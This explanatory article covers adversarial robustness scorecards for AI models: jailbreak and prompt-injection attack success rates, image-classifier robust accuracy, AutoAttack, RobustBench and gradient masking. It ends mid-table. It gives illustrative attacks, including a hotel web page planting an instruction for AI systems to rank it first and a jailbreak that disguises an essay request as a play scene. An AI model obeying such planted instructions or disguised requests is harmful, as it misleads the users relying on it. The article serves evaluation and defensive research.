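# Adversarial robustness scorecards: recording how each model version withstands attack

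## What an adversarial scorecard is

An adversarial scorecard is a record of how well one version of an AI model resists deliberate attempts to make it fail. Testers run a known set of attacks against that version, count how many succeed, and record the counts with the details someone else would need to repeat the test. They do this again for each new version the developer releases. Together, the records form a history, which is useful mainly if outsiders can check it.

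"Adversarial scorecard" is not an established term, and no standard appears to use it as of December 2026, but several organisations publish something similar. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems for MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and graded them on "jailbreak resistance". The research organisation FAR.AI publishes an *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which counts the universal jailbreaks found in each model (single attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain) and estimates the cost of finding one. IBM's product documentation, *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* (2025), describes a score for resistance to several categories of attack. Sima's *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (2025), on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses the word "scorecard". *Expanding ML-Documentation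 Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a security section, with test results, to model cards, the summary documents that developers publish with their models.

### Models, versions and deployed systems

An AI model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of a very large calculation, and weights, which are the learned numbers the calculation uses. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. In the simplest case, a model version is one checkpoint that the developer releases under a name and number.

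Users usually interact with a deployed system, which combines the model's weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer or an application builder places ahead of the user's words), settings, filters that screen inputs and outputs, and sometimes tools such as web search or email. An attack that works on the weights alone may fail against the whole system because a filter catches it. Maple and colleagues expect systems with such guardrails to resist attacks better than bare models, although their eight results cannot confirm this. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters when a developer lets anyone download the weights.

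Weights are stored in files, so a hash can easily identify them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. Two people who compute the same hash can be confident that they hold the same weights. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how trust scores drift across releases of open models, recommends that developers publish the exact checkpoint hash or release date next to any such score, along with the test date. But the hash covers only the weights, so it stays the same if the developer rewrites the system prompt or removes a filter.

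### Attacks, and how testers count them

An adversarial attack is an input that someone chooses to make a model fail. The oldest widely known examples concern image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes researchers who stuck black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier no longer recognised them, though a person still would.

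Language models face two further kinds of attack. A jailbreak is user input meant to make the model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil whose homework assistant will explain a book but won't write an essay might ask it for a scene in a play where a character reads a finished essay aloud. In prompt injection, the attack comes from material the model reads on behalf of a user who has done nothing wrong. If a traveller asks an assistant to compare five hotels, one hotel's web page might contain a line, which the traveller may never discover, instructing any AI system to rank that hotel first.

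Usage of "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" varies. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the MLCommons benchmark, treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection. Separating the terms is more useful for a scorecard, because the attacker is the user in a jailbreak and a third party in a prompt injection, and a system can be strong against one and weak against the other.

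Testers first need a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources the attacker has. Threat models vary widely. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model but may alter each picture only slightly. In the newer MLCommons benchmark, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, sends one prompt and gets one reply. A model's score under either assumption is weak evidence of how it would perform under the other.

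The attacks come in an attack suite, a fixed and versioned set of attacks and goals. Testers give the attacker an attempt budget, a set number of tries at each goal, and a judge decides which tries succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals the judge counts as achieved. Judges make mistakes. Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels and found that it had passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as harmful.

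A fixed suite can also make a model look more robust than it is, because real attackers are not limited to the attacks on the list, and no judge can correct for this. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack for the particular model or defence under test. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one research team used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences for classifiers. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran several families of attack against models from the AI developer Anthropic. Against one of them, Opus 4.8, fixed disguises of a harmful request worked in 0.17% of attempts, while an automated attacker that revised its wording based on the model's replies succeeded on 8.52% of the same requests.

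### Accuracy, safety and resistance

Testers have to measure three separate properties of a model: its accuracy on ordinary inputs, its safety when someone asks plainly for something harmful, and its resistance to attack. People can easily mistake a good result on one for evidence of another.

The gap between accuracy and resistance to attack is clearest in classifiers. On a leaderboard that Croce and colleagues published for one standard set of small photographs, the top-ranked model classified 92.23% of unaltered pictures correctly, but at most 66.56% once an attacker could adjust the pixels within a tight limit. The known methods for making a classifier robust usually reduce its accuracy on clean data, and Vassilev and colleagues describe this tension as inherent.

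With language models, people more often confuse safety with resistance to attack. Maple and colleagues put the same harmful requests to their eight systems twice, first in plain words and then inside a jailbreak. The difference between the two safe-response rates is called the resilience gap. On violent crime, 1.56% of responses to plain requests were unsafe (3 of 192), compared with 16.67% under attack. Sexual content had the highest unsafe rate on plain requests, 20.31%, and was the only category that improved under attack, to 17.67%.

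Three of the eight systems also gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. This could be real robustness, or it could mean that the model failed to understand the disguised request, that the judge failed to understand the reply, or that the model had learned to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless prompts. The results do not distinguish among these explanations, but they show why a scorecard needs a column for ordinary usefulness, since a system that does nothing is, in the benchmark's phrase, "vacuously safe".

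### Three versions of an invented model

Suppose a developer has released three versions of an assistant called Heron. All the figures below are made up. Suite A contains 200 harmful goals, with one prewritten jailbreak for each. Suite B has the same 200 goals, but another language model writes the attacks and can revise each one up to 20 times. Suite C contains 100 harmless tasks, such as summarising an inbox, each with an instruction planted in the material.

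| Version | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Plain harmful requests handled safely | ASR, suite A (fixed jailbreaks) | ASR, suite B (adaptive jailbreaks) | ASR, suite C (prompt injection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1.0 | 78% | 95% | 24% | 46% | 31% |
| Heron 1.1 | 79% | 99% | 6% | 43% | 30% |
| Heron 2.0 | 88% | 99% | 5% | 21% | not run |

Heron 1.1 looks much better on suite A, where successful attacks fell from 48 goals to 12. On suite B they fell from 92 to 86, which could easily be chance. One plausible explanation is that the developer trained version 1.1 on the attacks in suite A, or on similar ones. Heron 2.0 seems to be a real improvement, at least against jailbreaks. But a reader who wants to rely on the table still needs to know what each number measures, which numbers can be compared, exactly what the developer tested, and why an outsider should believe the record.

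The 6% and 43% figures for Heron 1.1 describe the same weights and the same goals, and most of the difference may come from the attempt budget and the freedom to adapt. Published figures also depend on what is counted. The 0.17% that Franco reports for fixed disguises is a share of attempts, and each harmful request went through six disguises. There were 80 successes and 7,826 requests, so the share of requests that got through at least once could be as high as 1.02%, six times the reported figure.

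Comparability is harder to achieve. If Heron's developer switched to a new judge between versions 1.1 and 2.0, the fall from 43% to 21% might be partly due to the judge. Judges can differ widely. In Franco's study, five language models judged the same 6,840 attempts, and the strictest rated 66.5% of them harmful while the most lenient rated 20.0% harmful. Franco used the same panel to compare three Anthropic models on matched attacks and found success rates of 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco acknowledges that a different attacker model drove the attacks on Fable 5.1, so part of the rise may be due to the attacker rather than the target.

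The label "Heron 2.0" also doesn't specify exactly what was tested. The developer may have tested the first two versions as bare weights and the third with an input filter switched on. The name may also cover several successive sets of weights, as has happened with OpenAI models. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research on language models, found meaningful differences in attack success between snapshots of these models that shared one public name, with GPT-3.5 Turbo varying the most.

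Everything in the table so far rests on the developer's word. The developer might have run suite B five times and kept the best result, or revised an old row later. An attestation is a signed statement that a given test was run on a given file with a given result. It makes a result harder to alter unnoticed, but it can't show that the test was good or that the developer didn't leave out a worse result. Goel and colleagues want organisations to keep a run log and a registry of hashes for auditors, covering prompts, responses, times, model versions and attack settings. Maple and colleagues add that verification should rest on retained evidence and independent review, not just the developer's statement.

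### Who would use one

Developers would use a scorecard to decide whether a version is ready for release, and for which purposes. Goel and colleagues suggest that an organisation decide in advance the largest loss of safety under attack it will accept for each type of harm, and how bad a later result must be to trigger a new assessment or a return to the previous version. On that basis, Heron's developer might have released version 1.1 as a chat assistant but not connected it to anyone's email, because 30% of planted instructions worked.

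A bank buying an assistant to read customers' messages would care far more about suite C than the other two, but the newest version has no figure for it. The bank could ask for the test, run the test itself, or stay with version 1.1 and add its own controls. It can stay only if the provider lets customers fix an exact version that will not silently change. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores AI providers on this, among other things. Red Hat argues that in regulated industries test results should come attached to the model "as a verifiable record". The company sells software for running AI models and so has an interest in the argument, but a bank that may later have to explain an incident to its supervisor does seem to need something like this.

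Regulators would use the scorecard to decide whether a developer's claims about its safeguards hold up, and whether to require further testing by a third party. For this use, omissions matter as much as results. Maple and colleagues hold that a benchmark meant to support procurement, release decisions or regulatory reporting must state why it includes or excludes each attack and type of harm, and what remains uncovered. The "not run" in Heron's last row meets that requirement better than an average over only the completed suites would.

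Researchers mostly want to know which defences work, so that others can adopt them. If the developer changed the weights, the filter and the judge between versions 1.1 and 2.0, researchers cannot tell from the table which change lowered the success rate. If somebody kept the responses from version 1.1, running the new judge on them would at least show how much of the drop was due to the judge.

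## Robust accuracy in image classifiers

Resistance to attack is easiest to define for image classifiers, because each test picture has one correct label and testers can set a numerical limit on an attacker's changes to the picture. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every change within that limit.

Write x for a picture, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and δ (delta) for the attacker's change. For N test pictures and a limit of ε (epsilon), the definition that Croce and colleagues use comes to

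$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for every}\ \delta\ \text{with}\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A picture counts as 0 if even one change within the limit makes the classifier get it wrong. Leaving the picture unaltered also falls within the limit, so a picture that the classifier already gets wrong counts as 0 too. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered pictures.

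### Distances and epsilon

The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for the size of the change, which researchers measure in several ways. A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any one number. The l-2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

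The most common limit is an l-infinity distance of 8/255. Researchers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so this limit lets an attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of the original 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128.

Most of the results below come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The usual l-2 limit for these photographs is 0.5 on the rescaled values. Within that limit, an attacker could change a single number by 127 steps or every number by a little over 2. The l-2 and l-infinity limits each permit some changes that the other forbids, so a model that withstands attacks under one may fail under the other.

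### Why attacks give an upper bound

Nobody can measure robust accuracy by trying every change to an image. Under the 8/255 limit, most colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take 17 values, which gives up to about 10^3,780 versions of that photograph. Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general.

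Testers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the classifier and counting the pictures it still labels correctly. If an attack finds a change that fools the classifier, the classifier is definitely not robust on that picture. If the attack finds nothing, the classifier may be robust on that picture, or the attack may have been too weak. The share of pictures still labeled correctly is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

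Suppose a classifier correctly labels all 1,000 unaltered pictures in a test set. Attack A makes it mislabel 300 of them and attack B makes it mislabel 250. Since 150 pictures are in both groups, the two attacks together cause errors on 300 + 250 − 150 = 400 pictures. A picture counts as robust only if no change causes the classifier to mislabel it, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. A tester who ran only attack A would report 70%, and one who averaged the two results would report 72.5%. A third attack might lower the 60% limit to 55% or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it.

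In an example from the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues test a model on 50 photographs, 46 of which it classifies correctly. One attack makes the model misclassify 19 of the 46, and another makes it misclassify 1 of the remaining 27, which leaves a robust accuracy of 26 out of 50, or 52%. A simpler attack on the same photographs had left 58%. The bound applies only to the photographs tested, which are a small sample. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the same model has a robust accuracy of 59.53% under a fuller set of attacks.

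### Certification and the lower bound

In certification, the tester tries to prove that no harmful change exists within the limit, rather than searching for one. If the proof succeeds for 350 of the 1,000 pictures above, true robust accuracy is at least 35% and at most 60%. Another 250 pictures have withstood every attack tried but have no proof, so their robustness is unresolved.

Formal verification can provide such a proof. It turns the network into mathematical constraints, and a solver checks whether any permitted input changes the answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described the solver-based methods of the time as workable only for very small networks. The RobustBench leaderboard includes a five-layer network, trained to make proofs easier, for which the two bounds on robust accuracy are close. Proofs cover 32.24% of the CIFAR-10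 test photographs, and the network still classifies 32.64% correctly under attack, a difference of 40 photographs out of 10,000. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly.

Randomised smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) put on its present footing, works with much larger networks. The tester makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ (sigma) and the winning class has at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then no change smaller than

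$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in l-2 distance can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.25, for example, the winner needs about 97.7% of the votes to guarantee a radius of 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Certified accuracy at a given radius is then the share of pictures for which the vote is correct and R is at least that large, as *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) defines it.

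The guarantee covers the voting procedure, not the original classifier run once. It is also statistical, because the tester can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. Each picture normally needs thousands of runs, but *RRISE* (2026) describes a way to replace them with one run of a second, specially trained model.

Certified scores can be very low for reasons that have little to do with how easily an attacker would succeed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several smoothing methods using l-1 distance, the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. One method certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3. When the underlying classifier had not trained on noisy pictures, the same method certified only 10.2% at the smaller radius, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. Croce and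 colleagues left lower bounds out of their benchmark partly because the bounds often badly understate robustness, especially for models not trained with certification in mind.

### AutoAttack

Weak attacks give a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and for years each research team chose and tuned the attacks on its own defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model.

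Three of the four use the gradient, a calculation of how the model's output would respond to a slight change in each number of the picture. They are:

- **APGD-CE**, which follows the gradient in steps, stays within the limit and shortens its steps when progress stalls. It tries to increase cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in training.
- **APGD-DLR**, which searches in the same way but tries to increase a ratio of differences between the model's class scores. Cross-entropy can give a gradient of zero when a model is extremely confident, even if a small change would fool it. The ratio doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, so it avoids this problem.
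- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.

The remaining attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It searches at random and needs only the model's output scores.

The attacks run in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break, and a picture fails if any attack succeeds. Using different kinds of attack matters a great deal for some models. Croce and Hein tested one that kept 89.48% accuracy against APGD-CE alone and 0% against APGD-DLR. On another, FAB left the clean accuracy of 79.28% unchanged, while APGD-DLR reduced it to 32.34% and Square Attack to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, lower than any single attack did, because they broke partly different pictures.

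When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models in 2020, they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a shortened run, which omitted the FAB attack and used a quarter of the test images, gave scores about 0.5% above those on the leaderboard. A record of "AutoAttack accuracy" should therefore include the version run and the number of images tested.

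### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Each table has a fixed threat model, so every model in it faces the same perturbation limit. The l-infinity limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The maintainers run the attacks themselves instead of copying developers' figures. They may temporarily list a model without having its weights, but they mark that result as unverified.

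The benchmark also excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that use randomness when they label a picture, or that solve an optimisation problem for each new input. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often just make gradient-based attacks harder to run. This is called gradient masking, where the gradients don't help find harmful changes even though those changes still exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree, which makes it harder to rule out than a yes-or-no property.

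These restrictions exclude real defences from the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias it, but prefer reliable scores for fewer kinds of model. They acknowledge, for example, that randomness can help prove guarantees, but it also makes the standard attacks much less effective.

Some overestimates still get through, so the software flags evaluations that may be unreliable. Square Attack uses less information than the gradient-based attacks, so it should rarely find much that they missed. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points, something is probably wrong with the gradients, and the software raises the flag. Croce and colleagues added the flag because of the model with 18.50% above, whose score fell to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one.

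The flag can't catch everything either, so RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders. The leaderboard shows each model's AutoAttack score alongside the lowest score anyone has demonstrated, headed "best known", and ranks models by the "best known" score. This seems to me the right choice for any scorecard built on attacks, since the lowest valid upper bound on robust accuracy is the most informative.

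### The leaderboard in 2026

As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 table for the 8/255 limit contained 98 defended models and one ordinarily trained model for comparison. The model that led with 66.56% when Croce and colleagues described the benchmark had dropped to eleventh. A model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) ranked first with 73.71%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) presented a modified version of that model, which ranked second. The modified version had a higher AutoAttack score, but an adaptive attack had reduced its best known robust accuracy below that of the original.

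| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Leader in 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The top two models differ by 61 photographs out of 10,000, and their order depends on which column is used to rank them. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) used the AutoAttack column and so named Amini and colleagues' model the most robust. On the harder CIFAR-100 table, the RobustBench leader had a robust accuracy of only 42.66%.

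Nearly all of the progress comes from adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training pictures and teaches the model to label the altered versions correctly. To measure the loss in clean accuracy, Bunzel compared the 98 defended models with the best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, which reaches 99.50%, and found that they trailed it by 12 points on average. Part of that gap is due to older or weaker architectures. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture, the defended models trailed by 7.6 points on average.

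The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 table date from 2024, and scores may not rise much further. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robust accuracy grows with model size and the amount and quality of training data, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching even human performance with existing methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. More computing has produced larger gains on ImageNet, where *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an l-infinity score 11.4 points above the previous record, from training on a much larger collection of pictures.

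The 90% figure also points to a flaw in the test. Researchers choose ε so that no permitted change should alter the correct label, but in a small study Bartoldson and colleagues showed people photographs that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. They estimated that about 10% of attacked photographs no longer fit their original labels, and that people would also score about 90%. To score 100%, a classifier would have to give some photographs their original labels even though a person would reasonably label them differently.

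### A score that needs no attack

Because attack results depend so much on the attacks used, it would help to have a score that doesn't require running any. Weng and colleagues proposed one in 2018 called CLEVER, which estimates how much an attacker must alter an image before the classifier's output could change.

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Suppose that "cat" leads "dog" by 6 points, and that the lead can't shrink by more than 3 points for each unit of distance. The attacker then has to move the picture by at least 2 units to turn the cat into a dog. Weng and colleagues proved the general version. If c is the predicted class, j is any rival and L_j is the fastest rate at which c's lead over j can shrink, then the smallest successful change is at least

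$$\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

This is a lower bound only if L_j is known, and L_j is very hard to calculate for a large network. CLEVER estimates it by measuring gradients at random points around the picture, then inferring the steepest rate in the neighbourhood with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating the largest possible value from a sample. In tests on several networks, including large ImageNet classifiers, Weng and colleagues found that the scores agreed with the size of the changes that strong attacks needed.

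Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimated bound may not hold. If sampling misses a small region where the lead falls by 30 points per unit, the attacker in the example needs to move only 0.2 units instead of 2.

His counterexample rounds each input number to one of 255 levels before passing it to an undefended classifier. This hardly changes an ordinary picture, so the classifier stays about as easy to fool as before. But the output is flat between levels, so practically every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero. CLEVER therefore rates the classifier as highly robust, as if its output never changed.

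The theorem behind CLEVER doesn't apply to functions with sudden jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep ramp, which satisfies the theorem's conditions but is so narrow that random sampling will almost always miss it. He adds that computers round all numbers, so gradients can vanish even in a network that nobody designed to hide them. When they do, the user gets a good score with no warning that the gradients have vanished.

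*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) responds to Goodfellow's criticism. CLEVER uses the raw class scores, before the final step in which very confident outputs can flatten the gradient. It also samples many points, so it should usually escape a small masked region. For rounding and similar operations, the paper adds an approximation that supplies a usable gradient. This deals with masking that the tester knows about. Goodfellow had already granted that such a tester may be able to fix the problem, and his harder point concerns testers who are unaware of it.

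In the original experiments, one of the defences that improved CLEVER scores was defensive distillation, a training method that *On Extensions of CLEVER* lists as a form of gradient masking. This raises some doubt about the scores but doesn't prove they were wrong, since CLEVER avoids the final step, where most of distillation's masking happens.

Gradient masking misleads both attacks and CLEVER. A failed attack still leaves a valid upper bound, though it may be loose, and a completed proof gives a valid lower bound. A CLEVER score, however, may be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

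Quick indices may still be useful for deciding which models to test properly. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes one that ran about 30 times faster than the full test and ranked ten models much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical order. A separate check for gradient masking detected 11 of 12 known cases. A developer with many checkpoints could use such tools to choose candidates, then record the AutoAttack and adaptive results for the version it releases.

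## Attack success rates in language models

Language model testers have no agreed equivalent of the epsilon ball, the set of altered images within a distance ε of the original.

Text has no natural measure of distance under which a small change reliably preserves meaning. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and translating it can change every word without changing what it means. Someone writing a jailbreak also has little reason to keep the change small, and may surround one harmful sentence with ten pages of fiction. Testers could still set a limit, such as 20 extra tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) at the end of the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there would be about 10^90 possible endings, far fewer than the permitted versions of one CIFAR-10 photograph. But a model that refused the request with every one of those endings might still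 comply after a paragraph of ordinary persuasion.

Allowing every possible text would make a worst-case score like robust accuracy of little use. For most current language models and most harmful requests, some text that works probably exists, so the score would be close to zero for all of them. Replies are also harder to score than labels, since a reply may be a refusal, a vague answer, nonsense or real help. Most systems also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal once and to help the next time.

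Testers therefore settle for an attack success rate (ASR), which is an average over chosen goals and attacks instead of a worst case.

### What an ASR estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability and illustrates this with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the usual one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, and concluding that the new treatment is better requires an inference about patients in general. If the 65% were a two-year survival rate and the 40% a three-year rate, the comparison would be invalid however many patients the trial included.

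In a jailbreak test, the underlying probability depends on:

- **the success criterion**, s, which defines the responses that count as undesirable, as an ideal expert would apply it;
- **the goal distribution**, 𝒟, which is the whole population of harmful requests that the test is supposed to represent;
- **the attack conditions**, 𝒞, which include the attacker's knowledge and resources, the target's settings, the number of tries, and whether the attacker sends one message or holds a conversation.

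Take an attack that turns a harmful request P into a new prompt τ(P), and a system L that gives one response. The underlying probability, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, is then

$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P));P)=1\,\big]$$

This is the chance that the attack succeeds on a request drawn at random from 𝒟. Nobody can observe α directly. The tester has a list of n requests in place of 𝒟 and a fallible judge J in place of s, and calculates

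$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(L(\tau(P_i));P_i)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that a comparison of the underlying probabilities would support the claim being made. Comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year survival rate fails this requirement. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each ASR accurately measures its underlying probability. A test can meet one requirement without the other. For example, a tester could define an undesirable response as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure its frequency perfectly, but no one could learn anything about safety from the result.

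Running the same procedure on both systems doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, because the developer may have trained one of them on the test's prompts. A comparison can also be valid when the procedures differ. For example, a test of toxic speech for a system used in Canada would need different prompts in English and French, but the same definition of toxic speech for both.

Attack success rates can also mislead when the test requests don't violate the policies they are supposed to violate. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreaks using 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories the figure exceeded 80%. These high rates may partly reflect flawed requests rather than unsafe models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one request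 asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Several requests asked only whether the model could do something forbidden, without asking it to do so.

Comparing types of harm is difficult for a similar reason. If a model fails on 20% of requests about sexual content and 2% of requests about violent crime, the requests about sexual content may be milder. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of requests are samples of what real users ask, because the rates then measure how often each type of failure occurs in use.

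### Attempts

More tries at a goal give the attacker more chances to succeed. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If p is 1%, this gives about 60% after 90 attempts. The formula applies to one goal at a time, and p can differ greatly between goals. The expected ASR for a set of goals is the average of the formula's results for each goal.

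Two models could both fail on 10% of single attempts, but in different ways. Model A might have a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the goal, while Model B always fails on one goal in ten and never on the others.

| Attempts at each goal | ASR, model A | ASR, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10% |

A one-attempt test can't distinguish these models, but a persistent attacker would achieve almost any goal with model A and only a tenth of them with model B. The developer would also have different work to do on each, because model B has a specific weakness that more training might fix, while model A's refusals are unreliable across all goals.

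Real models fall between the two. For a given one-attempt rate, the ASR at a larger budget is highest when every goal is equally vulnerable, because 1 − (1 − p)^K flattens as p rises. Putting the average p into this formula therefore gives an upper limit on the ASR, as long as the attacker doesn't improve with practice. A result well below that limit means that the model's failures cluster on certain goals.

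Published comparisons have given attacks different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that varies the settings controlling how the target chooses its words, without changing the request. On Llama 2 13B-Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported an ASR of 0.89, against 0.31 for an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation got 392 responses to each request (eight under each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while the established attack got only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses will include at least one success about 98% of the time. A fairer test would also have given the established attack 392 attempts, using the strings it produces during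 its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models to find out how much the settings themselves mattered. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. A higher temperature reduced the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, and even a small chance often produces a success within 49 tries. Most of the reported gain therefore came from combining randomness with many tries.

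They also sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model with a similar number of tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges weren't identical and some of the requests were the harmless ones described above. But it suggests that anyone who reports a jailbreak's best result from K tries should also report the plain request's best result from K tries.

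A metric's name may not show how successes were counted. Suppose a tester has ten jailbreaks, each of which works on a different tenth of the goals. The ASR is 100% if a goal counts as achieved when any of the ten works, but 10% if the tester reports only the most successful jailbreak. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, papers have used "Top-1" for both figures. Choosing the best jailbreak on the same goals used for the final score also tends to overstate how well it works on new goals.

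### How failures cluster in deployed models

Some developers now publish results for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of that model, includes a prompt-injection benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes in Britain and the United States. It has 28 scenarios in which a model writes code, uses tools or operates a computer, and encounters planted instructions. Gray Swan took 1,130 attacks from a public competition, choosing ones that had worked on several models. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen.

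If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed 3.0% of the time. Rounding explains some of the difference, but even if the 0.2% were rounded up from 0.15%, the result would be 2.2%. The Opus 5 figures therefore show mild clustering. Results for less robust models or more attempts show much stronger clustering. The table adds GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model on the same benchmark, and two older Anthropic models, with figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and, for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, from VentureBeat.

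| Model | One attempt | Larger budget | Ceiling from the formula | Reported |
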